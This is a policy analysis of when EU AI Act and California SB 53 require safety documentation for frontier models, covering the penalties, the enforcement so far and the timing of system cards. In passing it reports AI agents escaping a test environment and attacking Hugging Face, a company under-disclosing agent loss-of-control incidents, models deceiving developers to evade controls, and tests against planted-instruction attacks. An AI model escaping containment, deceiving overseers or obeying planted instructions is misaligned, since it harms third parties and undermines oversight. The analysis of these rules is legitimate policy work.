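Launching three days later brings the deadline for the documents forward by almost two years. Developers therefore had a reason to release models before the duties began, but at least one large developer, OpenAI, released a model five days afterwards (GPT-5, on 7 August 2025).

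### The Omnibus left these dates alone

The AI Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed to December 2027 the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates because of what people use them for. Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products now start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

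The amendments did not move the dates for general-purpose models. The amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu replaces the second paragraph of Article 111 and adds a fourth, but it does not change the third paragraph or the provision that started the duties for new models in August 2025.

The added paragraph gives providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Although it mentions "general-purpose AI systems", it does not affect the documents on the underlying model.

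### What providers must document by August 2027

By August 2027, the provider of an older model needs the same documents as the provider of a new one. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also have met the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make some allowance for what a provider can no longer change or find out.

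The allowance matters most for the public summary of training content. The AI Act sets no date for this summary, but the notice accompanying the AI Office's template requires providers to publish a new model's summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) describes the template's three parts: general information, a list of data sources and an account of how the provider processed the data. A provider that scraped the web must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped.

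A company that scraped the web in 2022 and later deleted its records may be unable to produce that list. Under the guidelines, it does not have to retrain the model or make it unlearn anything if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. It must disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and the summary.

Read literally, this excuses the company only from retraining. But requiring the company to explain missing information in the summary makes little sense unless it may also leave that information out. Clifford Chance sees "some leeway" here too.

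Lost records should matter less for reporting the size of the training data, because the template requires only a broad range. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fell into the top range for text, above 10 trillion tokens.

The allowance does not cover safety tests, and there is little reason it should. A company that still has the model can test whether it helps with cyberattacks as easily in 2027 as in 2025.

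Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act has no special rule for a model that its provider withdraws before August 2027. The provider could argue that it has nothing left to bring into compliance. Developers replace models quickly, so many older ones may be withdrawn without ever having the documents the Act requires.

In the meantime, a company can still use an older model as the reference when it claims the Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. The AI Office may therefore have to compare a new model with one for which it has never received a Model Report.

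### Can a successor inherit the later deadline?

Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and put it on the EU market in May 2025. In March 2026, after another 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, it releases a much stronger version under a new name. The company could argue that the new version's documents are not due until August 2027.

The argument relies on the Commission's concept of a life cycle, under which later training by the same provider does not create a new model. If the March version is legally the same model, it counts as having been on the market before August 2025. The guidelines seem to support this, because after quoting Article 111(3) they add: "This covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle."

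An earlier draft of the guidelines would have ruled out the argument. Under the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, a provider's own modifications could create a "distinct model" that needed its own documents. The threshold was about 3 × 10^21 operations for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. Above the higher threshold, the AI Office would presume that the risk had changed significantly. The reinforcement learning in the example used about 30 times the systemic-risk threshold.

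Clifford Chance points out that the final guidelines omit that rule. The firm concludes that the final text would "lend weight to an argument" for the later deadline, but it calls the Commission's answers partial and advises companies to weigh all the available guidance. It adds that if the provider carries out a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model and gets no extra time.

Another part of Article 111 helps the company's case. High-risk systems that were on the market before their rules apply are mostly exempt, but they lose the exemption if their design changes significantly. Legislators wrote no such condition for general-purpose models. A court could infer that they did not want one, though they may have thought it unnecessary because those models must all comply by 2027 anyway.

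However, the sentence about the life cycle could mean that once a provider has to comply, its duties cover the model's whole life, including training from years earlier. The purpose of the extra time also counts against the company. Providers needed it because they had built their models before the rules applied, whereas a company that trains a model further in 2026 knows the rules and can keep records as it goes. Finally, the Commission adopted its broad view of a model partly because providers must keep assessing risks throughout the life cycle, and it would be odd if that view let them postpone the assessment.

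On balance, the rule's wording favours the company, though its purpose does not. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively. A cautious provider would document the new version at release, especially since the argument could delay the requirement by two years at most.

### Outside companies get less time

On 1 July 2025, shortly before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons made the broadest case for the later deadline, arguing that it should cover every modified version of an older model, whoever made the changes. The firm said any line between small and large modifications would be arbitrary, and that it would be "farcical" to require documentation for a minor tweak but not for the original model. It added that nobody can meaningfully document a change to a model whose basic design is undocumented.

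That last point is a good one for an outside company, which may know little about how the original developer built the model, but much weaker for the original developer, which has the records. Yet the guidelines seem to help only the original developer. A company that significantly modifies someone else's older model must comply immediately, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Clifford Chance reaches the same view more tentatively.

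In the example, the reinforcement learning used half as much compute as the original training, which exceeds the one-third threshold for outside companies. An outside company that did the same work in March 2026 would have had to provide documentation of its changes at release, while the original developer could at least argue that its deadline was August 2027.

### Which model families does this affect?

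A model could inherit its predecessor's deadline only if the same provider had the predecessor on the EU market before 2 August 2025 and trained both models from the same large pre-training run. Outsiders can check release dates, but developers seldom disclose which pre-training run a model came from.

GPT-5 is the most prominent borderline case. If OpenAI built it by further training a base model already on sale in the EU, the company could claim the base model's later deadline. It could not do so if it started with a new pre-training run. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the advocacy group Open Future, treats GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models as covered from release. In December 2025 the group complained that it had seen no meaningful training summaries for any of them, only very brief descriptions in OpenAI's and Google's model cards. OpenAI could possibly cite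 the later deadline in its defence, but there is no sign that it has.

xAI's Grok 4 family raises the same question. Grok 4 came out a few weeks before the cut-off and Grok 4 Fast in September. xAI gives the same approximate start of training for both, so they may share a pre-training run, but a shared date does not prove it. Smaller models are harder still to classify, because developers often make them by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason why it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

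This question is becoming less important as companies replace their older base models. Maynard's dataset also includes summaries for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5, which suggests that OpenAI, Google and xAI are not waiting until 2027 to publish summaries for their newer models.

### California: no duty to catch up

SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 111(3), because its duty to publish a transparency report begins at deployment and applies only to deployments on or after 1 January 2026. A model trained in 2025 but first deployed in February 2026 therefore needs a report.

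The table assumes that a model reached the EU and California on the same day and was above both compute thresholds.

| First release | EU documents | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | Due by 2 August 2027 | None, unless the developer substantially modifies the model |
| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | Due from release | None, unless the developer substantially modifies the model |
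| From 1 January 2026 | Due from release | Due by deployment |

California and the EU can therefore treat the same large update in opposite ways. In the example, California would require a report by the day the March 2026 version was released if it was a substantial modification. In the EU, the developer could claim more time by presenting the update as a continuation of the older model.

SB 53 did not require developers to publish the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, even if those models passed the compute threshold, because they were released before it applied. GPT-4.1 has no system card, and California will never require one for the original version. Some of the state's other rules do cover older models. A large developer's safety framework applies across the company, and AB 2013 requires documentation of training data for systems released since 2022. AB 2013 is the earlier law, so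 California's legislators had already been willing to impose duties on existing products.

Exempting older models is reasonable if they are weaker than current ones and will soon be out of use. The exemption is harder to defend for downloadable models, because people can keep using their copies after the developer replaces the model. The exemption is also a problem for a hospital that still relies on a model released in autumn 2025. The model's developer may have to give the AI Office a full set of documents, but the hospital may have a right to see only the summary of training content, which contains no safety results.

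California could fix this by requiring a report on any frontier model that a developer still offers a year after the law took effect. Developers that had already published a good system card could reuse it, and those that did not want to write a report could retire the model.

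## Penalties, and who has enforced the rules so far

No authority in the United States or Europe appears to have fined a developer for a late or missing safety report. California's Attorney General has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 only since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers under the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Penalties in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. California has sued one developer, OpenAI, over the safety of its models, but the suit concerns a cyberattack, and its caption cites older laws rather than SB 53.

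### What each law allows

| Rule | Largest penalty | Who can seek or impose it | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through a court | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | Large frontier developers |
| New York, for a missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | The state office that runs the scheme, after notice and a hearing | Large frontier developers |
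| Illinois Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, through a court | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models, whatever their size |
| Voluntary pledges | None | Nobody | Nobody |

AGORA's text of SB 53 lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report a safety incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation". If a company's framework promises a system card on launch day and the card appears three weeks later, the company has arguably met two of these grounds, by missing the statutory deadline and by breaking its framework, which would raise the maximum to $2 million.

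The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although every frontier developer has to publish the seven items of product information. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could release a frontier model, publish nothing and face no penalty under SB 53. It would also face no penalty under SB 53 for lying about the model's catastrophic risks, though the law forbids that too. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state might still be able to use its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. But the penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation.

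Customers can't collect these penalties. Only the Attorney General can recover the penalty in California, and the New York act expressly creates no private right to sue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois Attorney General has exclusive authority to enforce that state's act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The hospital in the earlier example might have a claim under its contract with the developer, but it couldn't enforce the reporting deadline. Enforcement depends on the priorities of the three states' elected attorneys general.

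The EU's penalties are larger, and the Commission can impose them itself, whereas a state attorney general has to persuade a court. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission also has powers that no American state has under these laws. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, order a provider to fix a problem, and have the model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

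The Commission can fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but the launch-day deadline for the Model Report is in the voluntary code. To fine a signatory that sent its report a month late without permission, the Commission would have to tie the delay to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. That shouldn't be very hard, because the company chose the code as its way of showing compliance, but its lawyers could dispute the connection.

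*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) also describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years, up to a total of ten. Under that draft, a breach that ended in September 2027 could still lead to a fine in 2037, long after the model had become obsolete.

### Does each day of delay count?

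Neither the state laws nor the AI Act specifies whether each day without a report is a separate violation. If SB 53 had covered the 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card and the 42-day wait for Grok 4's, the maximum penalty would have been $1 million for each late report if it counted as a single violation, or $22 million and $42 million if each day counted separately. In New York and Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a daily count would bring the maximum for a 22-day wait to $64 million per state.

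It is more natural to read a late transparency report as a single violation than as a new violation each day. The duty is to publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a developer can miss that deadline only once. New York's legislators also set a daily penalty for companies that fail to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that they would have set one for transparency reports if they had wanted it. The best argument for counting each day is that a developer that has already missed the deadline would otherwise have little legal reason to publish the next day rather than the next month.

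A California court could partly solve this through the word "severity", by treating a 42-day delay as a single violation but a more serious one than a two-day delay, and setting a larger penalty. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine. In California, however, the penalty for that violation could not exceed $1 million, which a large developer would hardly notice.

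### The sums

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.006% of that, or just under eight minutes of revenue at the quarter's average rate.

From 2027, a single late system card could break all three state laws. With one violation per state, the maximum penalties would total $3 million for a company's first late card and $7 million for its second ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states). Anthropic takes in $7 million of revenue about every 55 minutes.

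For a hypothetical company with annual worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the EU maximum of 3% would be €1.2 billion, or about 11 days of turnover. The Commission could impose far less, and probably would if a report were sound but a week late. Still, a board of directors would discuss a possible €1.2 billion loss but might never hear about one of $1 million.

### Brussels has asked questions

The AI Office sent its requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In Mätzler's account, the cooperative approach of the previous year was over, and the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation drafted.

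Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. There were more than 30, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web that describes a Commission briefing.

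The blog describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of training content. If the blog's account is right, the second set is the closest any authority has come to enforcing a duty to publish a document about a model. However, the summary contains no safety results, and a request for information is only a first step.

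By October the safety requests had become more pointed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents got into other organisations' systems. The two companies had already voluntarily provided some documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

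Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The OpenAI agents ran on experimental models in a testing environment, so the dispute is probably at least partly about whether the Act can cover a model before its developer sells it, which remains unsettled. The answer would also matter for documentation, because the AI Office would have a much better case for asking about models before launch if the Act covers them during testing.

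高's article describes three new ways for outsiders to report a problem to the AI Office. Anyone can use a public complaint tool. Companies that build on a model, such as the software firm with the patient-records product, can complain if the model's provider hasn't given them proper documentation. People who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler.

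Some politicians think the AI Office is still too passive. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's summer incident from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office receives the Model Reports, so it knows when one is late without anyone reporting it. But it could settle a missed deadline with a phone call, and the public would not find out. The absence of fines so far is therefore weak evidence that signatories have met their deadlines.

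### California has sued, but not over a report

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and on 30 September the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

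California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definitions, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only above a high threshold for casualties or damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as well, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the state should have adopted his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047.

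On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" practices that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits, but it has not framed the case around safety documents.

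Two of the complaint's allegations would nonetheless fit SB 53's penalty clause fairly well: that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misled the public, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. To seek a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to connect these allegations to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's published framework.

The choice of law probably has more to do with remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, while Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the about 80 occasions on which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents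 as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single late report under SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, though, and the profits could be worth far more.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had been transparent since the attack, publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

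The Midas Project, a watchdog group, seems to have made the only public accusation that a developer violated SB 53. It accused OpenAI, which disputes the claim, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported. The state has not sued over it.

Outsiders can easily tell when a report is late, but the Attorney General will often need an insider to find out that one is incomplete or misleading. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such complaints. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as engineers on the safety team. It may not cover a marketing manager who knows that the launch came before the report. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of these reports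 each year, which should give the first official indication of how often employees allege violations.

On 12 November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want court orders, not penalties, so the suit doesn't conflict with the Attorney General's sole right to collect penalties under SB 53. If the court lets the suit proceed, developers in California could face legal action from private groups as well as the Attorney General.

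### Could federal law cancel the state penalties?

The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, and wants federal legislation instead. The US Justice Department and xAI have both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", meaning wherever federal law overrides it. That would require a new statute from Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already displaces California's. The president's opposition isn't enough. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a defence agency's contract barred a developer from publishing anything about a model, the developer could claim that it owed no transparency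 report even when it released the model to other customers.

Courts could also strike down disclosure laws as unconstitutional. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that in March a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and CAIDP, which supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

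An appeals court could decide the case narrowly or in a way that endangers every AI disclosure law in the country. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about the second outcome. SB 53 might be more exposed than AB 2013 in one respect. The languages a model supports are a matter of fact, but whether it could help cause a catastrophe is partly a matter of judgment, and courts are usually warier of laws that make companies publish judgments. On the other hand, SB 53 lets a developer make that assessment in its own words and under its own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their AB 2013 disclosures without suing, as Sokhansanj points out in a commentary on the case.

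This uncertainty lowers the expected cost of an already small penalty. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer sees a 20% chance that California would sue over a late report and a 50% chance that the law would survive until judgment. The expected cost of the maximum penalty is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. No action by Congress or an American court would reduce the fine in Europe.

These disputes probably have only a modest effect on developers' behaviour for now. The state laws are still law, and a developer has to decide what to publish on launch day, before it knows how the disputes will end. Unless Congress also cancelled liability for past violations, a company that ignored SB 53 in 2026 might still face a suit in 2028.

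### Are the fines too small to matter?

The argument that the penalties are too small starts with the cost of delaying a launch. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day and its safety report needs another 22 days, waiting for the report would delay or lose $220 million in sales. Launching on time without it would bring a fine of at most $1 million in California, so a company that compared only those two amounts would launch without the report.

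But the company can also launch on time with a short report. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments the company actually made, and an employee can write those in a few days. A $1 million fine easily exceeds the cost of that work, so California's penalty is not obviously too low to deter simple lateness.

The maximum penalty is much too low to deter a company from hiding bad news, and reports containing bad news are the ones readers most need to see. Suppose tests show that a model helps attackers far more than its rivals do, and the company expects publishing the finding to cost it $50 million in sales. Leaving the finding out would break the law, but the penalty for an incomplete report is at most $1 million. Even with a second penalty for a misleading statement, publishing would still be more expensive.

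Defenders of the state laws can answer that fines were never the main sanction and point to others, such as publicity. Breaking a law is more newsworthy than breaking a pledge, and Illinois will also require a published audit from 2028. But bad press was the only sanction in 2025, and Google and xAI still left users without a model card for weeks. Publicity probably works best on companies that market themselves as careful.

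Procurement could give developers a stronger incentive to publish on time. If a hospital group or a government department refused to sign a contract until it had read the system card, a 22-day delay in publishing the card could hold up a sale worth many times the fine. A legal duty helps such buyers because they can ask for a document the developer already has to produce. But the incentive depends on buyers asking, and many customers want the newest model on the day it comes out.

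The evidence is strongest for legal investigation. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No system card or transparency report had given the total. A company that knows investigators may read its internal test results has a good reason not to publish a misleading summary of them, whatever the size of the fine.

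Investigation also has limits. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. It took an attack on another company to start the inquiry, and an Attorney General with limited staff is unlikely to open one over a card published three weeks late.

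On balance, the EU's fine is large enough to deter companies by itself if they believe the Commission will use it. The American fines matter mainly because they give an attorney general grounds to investigate and sue, and that threat will weaken if nobody acts on it. A better penalty for lateness would increase with the length of the delay and the size of the company. For example, at 0.01% of quarterly revenue per day, a company with Anthropic's revenue would owe $1.7 million a day, or about $37 million for a 22-day delay. A company that had missed the deadline would then still have a reason to publish quickly.

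## Whether reports have come on time since the laws took effect

OpenAI published a system card on launch day for each of its 2026 releases in the table below, including a preview open only to selected partners. The one apparent delay since California's SB 53 took effect in January is a week's wait at Google, and whether it was a delay depends on which model Google was running. Most of the year's disputes have been about what reports published on time left out and whether developers followed their own frameworks. The law probably had little effect on the timing, because OpenAI was already publishing its main cards on launch day in late 2025.

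### Release dates and report dates since August 2025

The table measures time from the first announced access for outside users, including those in a limited preview. "Apparently" marks releases whose launch date is inferred from the card's date and wording.

| Release | SB 53 in effect? | First outside access | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
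| GPT-5.2 | No | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 18 December 2025 | 18 December 2025 | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | February 2026 | With the launch | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | Yes | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers it | 7, disputed |
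| GPT-5.3 Instant | Yes | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-5.6, preview | Yes | 26 June 2026, selected partners | 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6, general release | Yes | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026, updated card | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Yes | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

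The table mostly covers OpenAI. It has no rows for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon, or the 2026 models from xAI and Meta, so it doesn't show whether their cards were on time. The Google and xAI models would have been the most useful comparison, because those companies' users waited 22 and 42 days for cards in 2025.

OpenAI put the same date on its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). At first the model worked only inside Codex, the company's own coding agent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Other coding tools began receiving it on 9 February, so their users could read the card before they could use the model. Mowshowitz describes Claude Opus 4.6 as arriving with a 212-page system card.

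The GPT-5.6 preview is a harder test of whether reports come on time than a flagship launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with "a small group of trusted partners". Those partners had a card on the first day, while the first subscribers to deep research had waited 23 days for one. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) 13 days after the preview card. Both cards also cover Terra and Luna, the cheaper models in the family, although OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1.

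OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI had promised in *Path to Astra*, a post before the launch, to give its safety results in a system card "at launch", and it did. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the programming interface all at once, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date.

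Google's case is less clear. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

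The inference is plausible but unproven, since a model can also score higher by reasoning for longer. If the inference is right, and the model passed California's compute threshold, the card was seven days late under SB 53. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, whether the card was late depends on whether the update was a substantial modification, which Google decides by its own published test.

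The episode also shows a weakness of any table like this one. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is zero when counted from its announced launch. Outsiders can only count from the first access that a company announces or somebody notices, and a few business customers could have a model for weeks before that. The dates also come from the developers and don't include the hour. A gap of zero can mean that a company wrote its report faster or that it delayed the launch until the report was ready. Both are improvements for the hospital in the earlier example, but they place different burdens on the developer.

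### Reports that changed after publication

The launch-day date applies to the first version of a card, and OpenAI has since revised some of its cards. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions on three dates in the first month.

| Date | Days after publication | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 6 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to the model's training, and added to their stated limitations |
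| 9 September | 6 | Rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, removed a comparison chart and added examples |
| 22 September | 19 | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the original test had a wrong setting |
| 22 September | 19 | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Astra's results on updated alignment tests |
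| 29 September | 26 | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

A hospital that chose Astra for its HealthBench scores in early September relied on wrong numbers, but SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, not errors of that kind. The alignment revisions are closer to the law's subject. OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the first customers would have benefited from that warning on 3 September. The original card was probably still legally complete, since SB 53 asks only for summaries.

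The appendix on Sol and Luna was on time only if customers first got those models on or after 22 September. If a developer adds new models to an old card, the date at the top of the page no longer shows when each model's report came out, so readers need the change log to work out the time between a model's release and its report.

OpenAI also added to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, 25 days after the general release. The new passage gives results from GPT-Red, an AI system that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks, and which was used to test whether the models would obey planted instructions. The launch-day card had results for this kind of attack, but they came from known attacks, whereas GPT-Red searches for new ones. The same month, OpenAI issued a separate document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for updated versions of the models.

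These revisions are mostly to OpenAI's credit. Correcting numbers and dating the correction is better than leaving the mistake or fixing it silently, and SB 53 does not expressly require a change log for transparency reports. But the revisions make the timing gap a less demanding measure than it looks, because a developer could publish a card with little in it on launch day, add the important tests a month later and still have a gap of zero.

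Comparing one card with another is also risky. OpenAI warns that a card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores published at launch. For judging whether Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison in the Astra card is more reliable than one between the two launch cards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: did High cyber risk trigger another safeguard?

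OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on launch day, but within five days the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53. The accusation concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that ties safeguards to levels of capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this level required special safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

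OpenAI had already addressed this argument in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards before internal use. It said it had meant that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts had confirmed this.

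The defence is weak where it relies on proxies. OpenAI concedes in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It couldn't properly measure long-range autonomy either, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. Applying the same caution to both would have triggered the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had some positive evidence about autonomy, because it had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months and seen little sign of misalignment. By its own account, though, that monitoring reviewed events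 after they happened and would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. In its own note, OpenAI says the text could give that impression, which concedes that the text at least supports the critics' reading. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to what they wrote, and outsiders can't know about intentions that a company leaves out.

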